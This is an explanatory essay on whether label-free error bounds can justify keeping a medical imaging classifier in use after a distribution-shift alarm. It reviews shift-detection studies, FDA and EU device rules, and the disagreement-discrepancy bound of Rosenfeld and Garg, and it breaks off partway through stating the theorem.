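# Whether a label-free error bound can justify keeping a classifier in use after a shift alarm

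## What a shift alarm says and what an error bound adds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays that show a disease and those that do not. Before release, its developer counts its errors on cases for which people have already established the correct answers, called labels. That count measures performance only under the test's conditions. Hospitals later buy new scanners, change imaging protocols and admit different patients, so the classifier receives inputs unlike those in the test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, calls such changes data drift. According to the FDA's *Request for Public Comment* on AI-enabled devices, drift may lead to worse performance, and the usual one-time tests on stored data do not predict how a device behaves as conditions change.

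When labels keep arriving, the operator can score the classifier on recent cases, compare the result with its score on the original validation data, and react if the score has dropped by more than a set amount. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call this supervised monitoring.

In hospitals, labels often come late. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) notes that a diagnosis may follow the image by days, weeks or months, and that paying people to label a steady stream of images can cost too much. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts whether an inpatient will die within 14 days, so most patients have no label until two weeks have passed. Some labels never come. According to *Autonomous reporting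 of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, once software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, no radiologist reads those films, and the audits that used to catch discrepancies lapse. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes much of the monitoring that radiology departments do in practice as informal feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports.

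A monitor can still track the inputs, which are available as soon as an image arrives. Source data are labeled cases from the conditions under which the developer tested the classifier and the regulator authorized it. Target data are cases from after a change, and at first the operator has only their inputs, without labels. A shift alarm is a statistical signal that the distribution of inputs differs between the source and target data.

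In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation of input X to correct label Y, P(Y | X), stays fixed. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and now used on younger ones under the same diagnostic logic. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes, as when new clinical guidelines attach a different label to the same findings. An outbreak that raises the prevalence of a disease, which they list separately as label shift, generally changes P(Y | X) too, because the same faint shadow becomes more likely to mean illness. A new scanner can change either distribution. It may only make certain familiar images more common, or its processing may give healthy tissue a texture that used to indicate disease, so that the same image now needs a different label.

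A shift alarm does not establish whether the classifier still works well enough. To judge that, the operator needs a tolerance, which is the highest target error it has committed in advance to accept. A shift is benign if the error stays within this tolerance and harmful if it does not. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats harm similarly, as an excessive rise above the model's risk on source data. A covariate shift can be harmful, and a concept shift that affects few patients can be benign.

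### An illustrative case

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses a classifier to look for a disease that 8% of its X-ray patients have. On 20,000 labeled source cases, the classifier has an error of 6% and a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it catches) of 90%. Of the 20,000 patients, 1,600 have the disease, and the classifier misses 160 of them. The other 1,040 of its 1,200 errors are false alarms among the 18,400 healthy patients, so its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) is about 94.3%.

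The hospital reads 400 images a day. At source performance, the classifier makes 24 errors a day, about three of which are missed cases of disease. The hospital tolerates an error rate of up to 10%, or 40 errors a day, and also requires sensitivity of at least 80%. It needs the second limit because a classifier that called every image healthy would be wrong on only 8% of them, which is within the tolerance, but would find no disease.

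Then the hospital replaces a scanner, and a shift alarm fires. Nobody yet has labels for the new images.

### Why the alarm does not establish harm

Most shift alarms come from a two-sample test. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, ran a typical one on chest X-rays. They took 200 reference images and 200 later ones, reduced each to a short list of numbers from inside a classifier, and measured the distance between the two groups' averages after a nonlinear transformation. This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They shuffled the 400 images into two random groups 999 times and recomputed the distance each time. The alarm fired if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles gave a distance as large as the real one.

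Whether a shift test raises an alarm depends partly on how many images the operator has collected. Kore and colleagues simulated shifts by raising the proportion of men among the patients. With samples of 500 images, their test never came close to significance. With 4,000 images, it reached significance at the usual 5% level once the proportion had risen by 40%. The invented hospital would need ten days to gather 4,000 images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found that detection rates for overhead photographs climb as the window of images grows. An alarm therefore reflects the size of the sample as well as the size of the change, and neither measures how many errors the classifier makes.

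Badea and colleagues also built changes that cannot do harm because they leave a classifier's outputs the same. The last step of each classifier they studied multiplies 1,024 internal numbers by a fixed matrix of weights W to produce 18 outputs. If a change δ to the internal numbers satisfies Wδ = 0, it alters the representation but none of the outputs. They applied such changes at three sizes in each of two public classifiers. The monitor on the internal numbers fired all six times, and the monitor on the outputs never did. When they altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, the internal monitor fired in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. These percentages may not carry over to a working clinic, because the image alterations were artificial and both classifiers fell short of the quality standard the team had set beforehand. Neither limitation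 affects the six harmless changes, since algebra guarantees that they leave the outputs unchanged.

The absence of an alarm is no more reliable as evidence than an alarm. In a follow-up on two other models, the same team changed the outputs directly. The internal monitor never raised an alarm, even when the changes made the predicted probabilities measurably worse.

Evidence from a working hospital system points the same way. Kore and colleagues ran monitors over 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift monitor detected the first wave after some delay, while the classifier's AUROC hardly changed. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with a given finding a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Chance gives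 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, the reported AUROC was an average over 14 findings, and in the team's simulated shifts, performance on single findings changed more than the averages did. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that an average can also hide a decline in one subgroup of patients.

The clearest numbers come from *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026), which tested two tabular foundation models on 14 datasets, each with a source part and a shifted target part. These models are networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and can then classify the rows of a new table after reading some labeled examples, with no further training. On four of the datasets, where the model lost little accuracy or even gained some, the study measured how well five standard detectors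 could tell source batches of 128 cases from target batches. The AUROC here therefore measures how well a detector spots a shifted batch, not how well the model classifies.

| Dataset (source → target) | Change in accuracy, points | Nearest neighbors | MMD | Mahalanobis | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission (emergency → elective admissions) | +2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
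| Bank marketing (calls before → after the Lehman collapse) | −4.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Credit default (university → graduate-school clients) | −2.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Income survey (one US state → another) | −3.1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The first three detectors measure how far a batch lies from the source data in the model's internal features, and each scored above 0.9 on all four datasets. Energy and MSP (maximum softmax probability) rely on the model's confidence and scored above 0.9 on only some of them, although the paper's caption attributes that result to all five detectors. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, MMD fired on practically every target batch from all four datasets. It also fired on practically every batch from Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the move to a new hospital with different scanners and stains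 lowered the model's accuracy by 8.9 points. An operator who saw only the alarm could not have told the diabetes data, where the model improved, from the tissue images, where its errors nearly tripled. The team's own monitor, designed to fire only on harmful shifts, did better on several other benign shifts but still fired on over 90% of the diabetes and bank batches.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.84 points, and as benign otherwise. They derived this threshold from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays by chance. With 1,280 cases and a 5% chance of error, it is √(ln 20 / 1,280) ≈ 0.0484. The threshold separates a drop in accuracy from sampling noise, and no clinician chose it as an acceptable loss. Four times as many cases would halve it to about 2.4 points, and the bank, credit and income shifts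 would then all count as harmful if their losses stayed the same. On the bank data, the error rose from 9.8% to 14.1%, which would be harmful under the invented hospital's tolerance of 10%. The study shows that strong alarms can accompany small losses or none, but not that an operator could accept those losses.

A short formula in the same paper explains why alarm and harm come apart. For each kind of case, let r be its frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data, and let ℓ be 1 if the classifier gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

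target error − source error = average over source cases of (r − 1) × ℓ.

Where the classifier is right, ℓ is zero, so the term is zero too. If the new scanner doubles the frequency of the cases that the X-ray classifier gets wrong, the error rises from 6% to 12%, which exceeds the tolerance. But even a large change in the relative frequencies of the other 94% leaves the error at 6%, though a detector that looks at all the images will still fire. The formula assumes that every kind of target case also occurs in the source data, which may not hold for a new scanner. Using it also requires knowing which cases the classifier gets wrong, and on target data that takes labels.

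Some alarms matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system alongside normal care at 12 British screening sites, a distribution shift forced them to recalibrate its decision threshold. So an operator can't ignore alarms or assume that each one means the classifier has failed, and wants some estimate of the harm before the labels arrive.

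### From a favorable bound to continued use

A label-free error bound is an upper limit on target error that the operator computes from labeled source data and unlabeled target data. One way to compute it is to train a second classifier to agree with the deployed one on the source images and disagree with it on the target images. The limit is valid only under a stated assumption, which the operator cannot confirm from the unlabeled data. The p-value or distance between feature averages behind a shift alarm has no fixed relation to a tolerance of 10% error, but the bound is itself an error rate, so the operator can compare it directly with the tolerance. A bound at or below the tolerance is called a favorable bound.

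Suppose an alarm fires after the scanner replacement, and the hospital computes an error bound of 10% or less from the new images. The hospital may be tempted to conclude that the shift is benign and to keep the classifier in use for that reason.

An error bound can fail to justify keeping the classifier in use for several reasons. The images used to compute it may not represent future patients. For example, if they mix the last days of the old scanner with the first days of the new one, they dilute the new scanner's effect. The assumption behind the bound may be false for this scanner even if it held for many earlier shifts, and a good record on those shifts may be poor evidence about this one. Even if the bound holds, it limits only total error, and the hospital has also promised a sensitivity of at least 80%. The hospital may also have chosen its tolerance, or its method of computing the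 bound, after seeing which choice gave the answer it wanted.

Even a sound conclusion that a shift is benign may not justify keeping the classifier in use. That decision affects patients, and the hospital may not be the only party with a say in it. The manufacturer has its own duties once a device's performance comes into question, and a regulator may want evidence that no calculation on unlabeled images can supply.

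## Who must prove that the shift is harmless, and what device rules require

After the alarm, the hypothetical hospital has a favorable error bound but no labels. How much the bound must prove depends on whether the hospital presumes the classifier is safe or demands evidence that it is. If it presumes safety, it keeps the classifier in use unless someone shows that it no longer performs acceptably, whereas if it demands evidence, it keeps the classifier only if someone shows that it still does. The two rules therefore lead to opposite decisions while the new error rate is unknown.

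An operator who presumes the classifier is still safe has little need for the bound, except to reassure colleagues worried by the alarm. But if the operator requires evidence of safety, the bound may be the only justification for keeping the classifier in use until labels arrive, so any weakness in it matters.

### The case for each default

A regulator reviewed the classifier's performance before authorizing it, but the alarm has passed no such test. Shift detectors fire on many harmless changes, including the one in the diabetes data, where Nguyen and colleagues saw accuracy improve. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, the FDA also concedes that factors that can change a device's performance "may not always raise concerns about patient harm."

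If the hospital switched the classifier off after every alarm, it would also lose the use of it during false alarms. A weekly shift test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 2.6 alarms a year even if nothing ever changed. If collecting labels took two weeks each time, the classifier would be off for about five weeks a year. Radiologists would then read 400 images a day without it, perhaps later or less accurately than before. A hospital that switches its classifier off after every alarm also has a motive to make its monitor less sensitive.

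However, wrongly keeping a classifier can do far more harm than wrongly withdrawing it. Of the hospital's 400 daily patients, 32 have the disease. If the new scanner cut sensitivity from 90% to 60% and left specificity unchanged, the classifier would miss about 13 of them a day instead of three, or some 134 more over two weeks. Its total error would be only 8.4%, so a correct bound of 10% would not reveal the problem. Withdrawing a classifier that still works would slow reading for two weeks. How much the harms differ depends on what replaces the classifier, since overworked radiologists with a backlog miss cases too.

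Evidence that the shift is harmless should also be required because of who controls the data. The manufacturer holds the source data and decides what the product records, and the hospital holds the new images and, eventually, the diagnoses. Patients hold none of this data. The manufacturer and hospital are therefore best able to show harm, but they would also have to pay for the investigation. If the classifier stays in use until someone shows harm, a lack of labels works in the product's favor, whereas requiring evidence gives them a reason to investigate.

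The original authorization is also limited support for keeping the classifier in use, because it was based on data from other inputs. In the draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the equipment that produced their data and to break down test results by equipment, for example by camera brand. If the hospital's new scanner was not among the machines tested, the test results are little evidence of how the classifier performs on it. If the product's instructions restrict it to listed scanners and the new one is not listed, the hospital is using the product outside its authorization, and an error bound cannot change that.

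The authorization is still a fair reason to keep a classifier running while the hospital investigates an alarm. But it isn't evidence of how the classifier performs on a scanner that nobody tested, and it becomes a weaker reason the longer the hospital goes without labels.

### How the device's risk changes the burden

The same shift alarm can justify stricter demands on some devices than on others. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or other open-ended output). It sorts their functions by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The level of evidence and monitoring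 could rise with the risk. However, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026) points out that the FDA does not specify how much scrutiny each combination would bring, or how the scheme maps onto the legal device classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).

The same reasoning applies to the X-ray classifier, although it isn't generative. If a radiologist reads every film and the classifier only moves suspicious ones up the queue, a harmful shift would delay some diagnoses, but the radiologists' reports would soon provide imperfect labels. Presuming safety for a few days is defensible in that case. If the classifier instead signs off normal films by itself, a missed case gets no second look and usually no label. The hospital should then want positive evidence of safety before keeping the classifier in use. A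 favorable bound is weak evidence, because no routine check would show if the bound were wrong.

Having a clinician involved doesn't automatically make a device low-risk. At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, questioned how much protection a nominal human review gives. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports from the session that a hospital can require someone to look at each X-ray, but requiring a brief glance doesn't establish how often reviewers catch serious errors. The FDA's draft guidance adds that users are less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated, or when a device predicts future events, because the clinician who sees the outcome may not be the one who saw the prediction.

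The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) accepts that duties should grow with risk, but it told the FDA that a grid of risk categories could impose very different burdens on nearly identical devices, and that manufacturers would then design around the category boundaries instead of the actual risk. This objection favors an alarm policy whose requirements tighten gradually as the possible harm grows, for example by requiring more labels sooner.

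### Binding duties in the United States

Most of the binding US duties fall on manufacturers, under Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 820 requires a quality system with procedures for investigating and correcting problems. An amended version, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on February 2, 2026. Part 803 requires reports to the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and Part 806 requires reports about certain device corrections and removals.

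A shift alarm does not by itself require a report, but a drop in performance may. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include claims in the product's labeling. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If the X-ray classifier's labeling states 90% sensitivity and labeled images from the new scanner show 60%, the drop would probably qualify. The duty begins when the manufacturer has information that "reasonably suggests" such a malfunction, even if there is no proof that a patient was harmed.

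According to Lenz, the quality system rules tie verification after release to design changes, but the performance of a generative AI device may drift without any discrete modification. The same is true of the X-ray classifier, since the hospital bought a scanner and nobody changed the classifier's design. The manufacturer still has to manage the risk and investigate problems that come to its attention, but the design change that would normally call for new testing has not occurred.

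### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes two separate jobs for a monitoring plan. One is to identify and assess changes in the model's performance. The other is to watch for possible causes of such changes, including shifts in input data, changes in disease prevalence, corrupted data and changes in how people use the device. Under this scheme, a shift alarm is a reason to assess performance but does not count as an assessment.

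A label-free error bound fits neither job neatly because it uses only inputs from the new scanner, but its result describes performance. The monitoring section of the FDA's draft does not mention such bounds, so it neither accepts nor rejects them. The draft's recommendations for testing before release define a reference standard, the best available truth about each patient's condition. This may suggest that the FDA would also want labels after release, but the draft does not require them for monitoring.

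Whether a manufacturer must have a monitoring plan reviewed before release depends on how the device reaches the market:

- A 510(k) submission shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan here, unless the rules for that type of device call for one.
- A De Novo request covers a new type of device of low or moderate risk. The FDA may make a monitoring plan a "special control," which later devices of the same type must also meet.
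- Premarket approval is the route for the riskiest devices. The FDA may make a monitoring plan a condition of approval.

A manufacturer must follow a plan attached to its device through a special control or a condition of approval, even though the guidance recommending such plans isn't binding. If the hospital's classifier has such a plan, its wording may determine what happens after an alarm, so the hospital should ask the manufacturer for the plan before computing an error bound.

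The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the lower-priority B-list. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device center, said the center was reviewing comments and planned a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on October 1 the agency moved it to its top priorities for the following 12 months. No report of a final version had appeared by early December. Even a final version would not be law. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities."

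The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get changes to an AI device authorized in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The guidance covers changes to the device, so it does not help the hospital determine whether an unchanged classifier still works on a new scanner. If the authorized plan covers recalibration for new scanners, it may shorten the repair, because the manufacturer can recalibrate without a new submission. The manufacturer must still validate the result as the plan prescribes.

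### What the FDA is still considering

In its September 2025 *Request for Public Comment*, the FDA asked what should trigger a more intensive assessment and how manufacturers and hospitals define and respond to a decline in performance. An operator faces the same questions after a shift alarm. The agency mentioned detecting changes in inputs and outputs as a way to identify drift, but did not explain how to judge performance from such changes. It was most interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use and supported by real-world evidence, a demanding standard for a label-free error bound. The request imposed no duties and neither endorsed nor excluded such bounds.

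The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is also nonbinding. By its own terms, it sets no expectations about evidence, so it can't be cited for or against label-free bounds. It does show what kinds of monitoring the agency has in mind. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists periodic re-benchmarking, periodic clinician review of sampled cases, and monitoring for degradation or drift.

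Re-benchmarking, which means running the device on a standard test again, can reveal that a supplier has altered the underlying model. But it would not show the invented hospital how the new scanner affects performance in the clinic, because an unchanged classifier would again make 1,200 errors on the same 20,000 source images. The benchmark would need labelled images from the new scanner. Clinicians can supply those labels by reviewing sampled cases, provided they can establish the right answer from what they see. Drift monitoring needs no labels, but it would only detect a shift, which the hospital's alarm has already done.

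According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorization in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward, and how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Accepting more uncertainty would strengthen the demand for evidence after an alarm. If the FDA authorizes a device with open questions because monitoring has been promised, the authorization is a poor reason to presume that the device is safe under new conditions.

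The nonprofit ECRI may produce a practical way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. ECRI's Schabacker said on November 18, 2026 that it had an FDA contract to help develop one and was looking for US hospitals to take part. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker gave no timetable. The project has no published criteria yet, including any for input monitoring or label-free evidence. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a device seems to fail, including by suspending it.

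### European law and the risk-management standard

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745) has applied since May 26, 2021 and binds manufacturers directly. Article 83 requires a post-market surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk class. The manufacturer must actively and systematically collect and analyze data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime. If it finds that corrective action is needed, it must act and inform the authorities. It must report at least every two years for Class IIa devices and at least every year for Classes IIb and III. Class I devices need only a report that the manufacturer updates when necessary.

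Annex III of the same regulation requires the surveillance plan to contain suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. The regulation doesn't distinguish input monitoring from performance monitoring, and doesn't mention label-free estimates. A manufacturer could propose an error bound as one of its indicators, but would then have to explain how a limit on total error informs a judgment about benefit and risk.

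Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, to check whether it still complies with the Act. AI medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale. Article 72 doesn't treat input monitoring as a separate task or mention label-free evidence. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet bind device manufacturers as of December 2026.

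Article 26 of the Act comes closer to a default rule. If an organization has reason to consider that a high-risk system it uses may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The Act doesn't require proof of harm first, but it also doesn't specify whether an unexplained shift alarm is reason enough.

Manufacturers in both jurisdictions commonly organize this work around ISO 14971, the voluntary international standard for managing medical device risks. Lenz summarizes its approach as evaluating the probability and severity of harm. Under the standard, manufacturers also keep collecting information after release and review whether the risks they accepted are still acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard does not separate input monitoring from performance monitoring, and it has no rule about label-free evidence. A label-free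 bound could inform only part of a risk review, because it gives only an upper limit on the classifier's error rate. The probability of harm also depends on whether a radiologist catches the error, and severity depends on which patients the classifier gets wrong.

| Text or project | Binding in December 2026? | Input versus performance monitoring | Label-free error evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Parts 803, 806 and 820 (US) | Yes | No explicit distinction | Not mentioned |
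| FDA draft guidance on lifecycle management, January 2025 | No | Separate items in a monitoring plan | Not mentioned |
| FDA guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | No, though final | Concerns changes to the device | No rule |
| FDA request for comment, September 2025 | No | Asks about both, does not connect them | Not mentioned |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | No | Lists degradation and drift together | No position |
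| ECRI project | No | No criteria published | No criteria published |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Requires performance data, no separate input duty | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Not yet for medical devices | Requires performance data, no separate input duty | Not mentioned |
| ISO 14971 | No, voluntary standard | No explicit distinction | No rule |

A manufacturer can include an error bound in its risk file, but a regulator may find it inadequate. The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for an alarm to find out. The FDA encourages companies to seek feedback on a monitoring plan through its Q-Submission program, which handles questions ahead of a formal application. A company that intends to rely on a label-free bound could describe the method and its assumptions there and ask what else the agency would want to see.

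### The dispute over stricter monitoring

Not everyone thinks the FDA should ask for more. In *Request for Comments*, a post on an FDA law blog, Newberger (2025) questioned what authority the agency would have to impose monitoring requirements on devices it had authorized without them. Newberger thinks that special requirements for AI devices would need a change in the statute, and that duties after release should suit all types of device, even if the methods of collecting information differ. Lenz likewise thinks that some ideas in the 2026 discussion paper may need new legal authority. That paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

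These objections apply only to new duties. A manufacturer that learns of a dangerous malfunction must report it whether or not Congress passes a law about drift. The objections are stronger against a general requirement to check for declines in performance, using labels, in every hospital that uses a product. Such checks would be expensive, and the legal basis for requiring them is less clear.

The 2025 position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by four researchers at Arizona State University, argues for stronger monitoring. It describes current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The review studied gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so publicly.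 The low figure is also consistent with FDA practice, since the agency doesn't usually require such plans in 510(k) submissions.

The paper's remedy is to monitor with statistical tests that have known error rates, and to keep tests for a change in the data separate from tests for a decline in performance. One performance test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a set amount since before deployment. The other checks whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum, which for the hospital would be 90% accuracy. Both need labels from after deployment. A separate test checks for changes in how errors are distributed across patients, to catch declines confined to one group.

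The paper adopts the presumption of safety. Both of its performance tests take acceptable performance as the null hypothesis, which a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject. If the hospital labeled 50 images, the classifier would have to get at least ten wrong before a standard 5% test rejected an error rate of 10% or less. A classifier whose error rate had risen to 15% would pass almost 80% of the time. The paper recommends testing against the earlier baseline to demonstrate sustained performance, but a pass on so few labels is weak evidence of that. It also calls for operators to control the rate of missed declines, which would require them to collect more labels.

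The paper also considers three other approaches. Continual learning updates the model as new data arrive, but it usually needs frequent labels and leaves auditors with a product that keeps changing. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred, but it depends on well-chosen prior probabilities, which clinics rarely have, and does not show which part of the data changed. Conformal methods flag new cases that look unusual compared with earlier ones. They assume that the order of cases carries no information, which is often false for hospital data because patients, sites and treatments change over time.

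The paper calls the shortage of labels an open problem. It suggests substitutes such as billing codes or laboratory results, and methods for choosing which cases to label, but warns that substitutes can be noisy and can become less reliable over time. It also says that tests for covariate shift assume a fixed P(Y | X), which is "typically unverifiable in practice" without explicit testing. Many label-free error bounds need that assumption or a similar one, so a manufacturer that offers such a bound as proof of acceptable performance has to defend the assumption as well as the bound.

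## Computing the bound and reading what it covers

A manufacturer has to know where the assumption behind a label-free error bound enters the calculation in order to defend it. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use the assumption in only one step. The rest of their bound is arithmetic and a standard statistical inequality.

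### Putting a critic in place of the truth

Write y* for the rule that gives every image its correct label. A classifier's error is the rate at which it disagrees with y*. The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is their rate of disagreement on target data minus their rate on source data, and y* can serve as one of the two. If the X-ray classifier is wrong on 6% of the source images and 9% of the new scanner's images, its discrepancy with y* is 3 percentage points. In general,

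target error = source error + discrepancy between the classifier and the truth.

This is true by definition, since the right-hand side adds the source error and then subtracts it again. The hospital knows the source error but can't compute the discrepancy, because doing so requires the correct labels for the new images.

Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace the truth with a critic, a second classifier that they train to agree with the deployed one on source data and disagree with it on target data. Imagine that the critic's answers were the correct ones. The deployed classifier's error would then have risen by exactly its discrepancy with the critic. The actual truth has no tendency to make the classifier look bad on the new images, whereas the training pushes the critic to do just that. So they assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's, which gives

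target error ≤ source error + discrepancy between the classifier and the critic.

The assumption is plausible for many shifts, but the unlabeled images cannot confirm it for this one.

The bound is useful only if the critic's flexibility is limited. The shift alarm fired because the new scanner's images look different, so a flexible enough critic could learn to recognize the scanner, then agree with the classifier on every old image and disagree on every new one. The discrepancy would then be 100% and the bound would be worthless. Older theory had a similar problem because it took the worst case over all pairs of classifiers of a given kind. According to Rosenfeld and Garg, the resulting bounds were usually too loose to use.

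Rosenfeld and Garg solve this by allowing only linear critics. A linear critic takes numbers that the deployed network already computes, forms a weighted sum for each class, and picks the class with the highest sum. They cite experiments in which linear functions of a good network's internal features could label shifted data accurately. If some linear critic comes close to the true labels, then the largest discrepancy among linear critics should be at least as large as that of the true labels. A weaker critic yields a smaller discrepancy and therefore a smaller error bound, but if the critic is too weak, the bound falls below the true error.

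### Training the critic

Training the critic requires no labels. The training penalizes the critic for disagreeing with the deployed classifier on source images, whether or not the classifier is right, and for agreeing with it on target images. With only two classes, the penalty on target images amounts to ordinary training with the classifier's answers reversed. Rosenfeld and Garg repeat the training from several starting points and with several settings, then keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on images held out of training. The bound uses source labels only to compute the source error.

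Keeping the largest discrepancy matters because every shortcoming in the training lowers the bound, so a hospital that stops training too early gets a more reassuring number than one that trains properly. Training maximizes a smooth substitute for the discrepancy, because a count of disagreements changes in whole steps and gives the optimizer no slope to follow. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found that, with three or more classes, the substitute Rosenfeld and Garg used can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Marchant and colleagues proposed a substitute without this flaw, and it reached a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. The two substitutes are identical for two classes, so the flaw doesn't affect the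 X-ray classifier, but a hurried or badly tuned training run can still find too small a discrepancy.

The person computing the bound must also choose which of the network's values the critic takes as input. Rosenfeld and Garg tried the internal features and the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. For networks not trained to make source and target data look alike, the bound was on average 28 points from the true error with the features and 15 points with the logits, so they report most results for the logits.

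That choice looks risky for the X-ray classifier. If the network ends in a single disease score, a linear critic that sees only this score can only move the cutoff between "healthy" and "diseased" or reverse all the answers. If the new scanner blurs one kind of lesion so that diseased and healthy patients get the same score, no cutoff could represent that failure. A critic with access to the internal features might represent it, but the bound would be looser.

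*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) changes how the critic is trained. Where source and target images overlap, the original training requires the critic to agree with the classifier on some images and disagree on nearly identical ones. ODD, short for overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, gives less weight to disagreement on target images that resemble source images. The critic then agrees with the classifier more often. In Mishra and Liu's tests with logits, the bound's average distance from the true performance fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, with some loss of coverage. The method also assumes that, where the two sets overlap, the classifier errs no more often on target images than on source images.

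Mishra and Liu's general formula also has a term, λ, for a labeling function that has changed. It is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of the permitted kind could achieve. If the new scanner gives healthy tissue a texture that used to indicate disease, no single rule fits both scanners and λ is above zero. Computing λ requires target labels, so in practice they assume one labeling function for both data sets and set λ to zero. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes the same gap in earlier theory, where the part of the bound for a changed relation between input and label cannot be estimated from data.

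### The theorem

The hospital measures its rates on samples, which may be unrepresentative by chance, so the bound needs a third component. Rosenfeld and Garg prove that, if the assumption about the critic holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T) ]

where

- h is the deployed classifier and h′ is the critic;
- ε_T(h) is the classifier's true error on target data, which nobody knows yet;
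- ε̂_S(h) is its measured error on the labeled source sample;
- Δ̂(h, h′) is the measured discrepancy, or the rate at which h and h′ disagree in the target sample minus the rate at which they disagree in the source sample;
- n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target images in those samples, not counting images used to train the critic;
- δ is the failure probability, the chance of an unlucky sample that the operator is willing to run;
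- ln is the natural logarithm.

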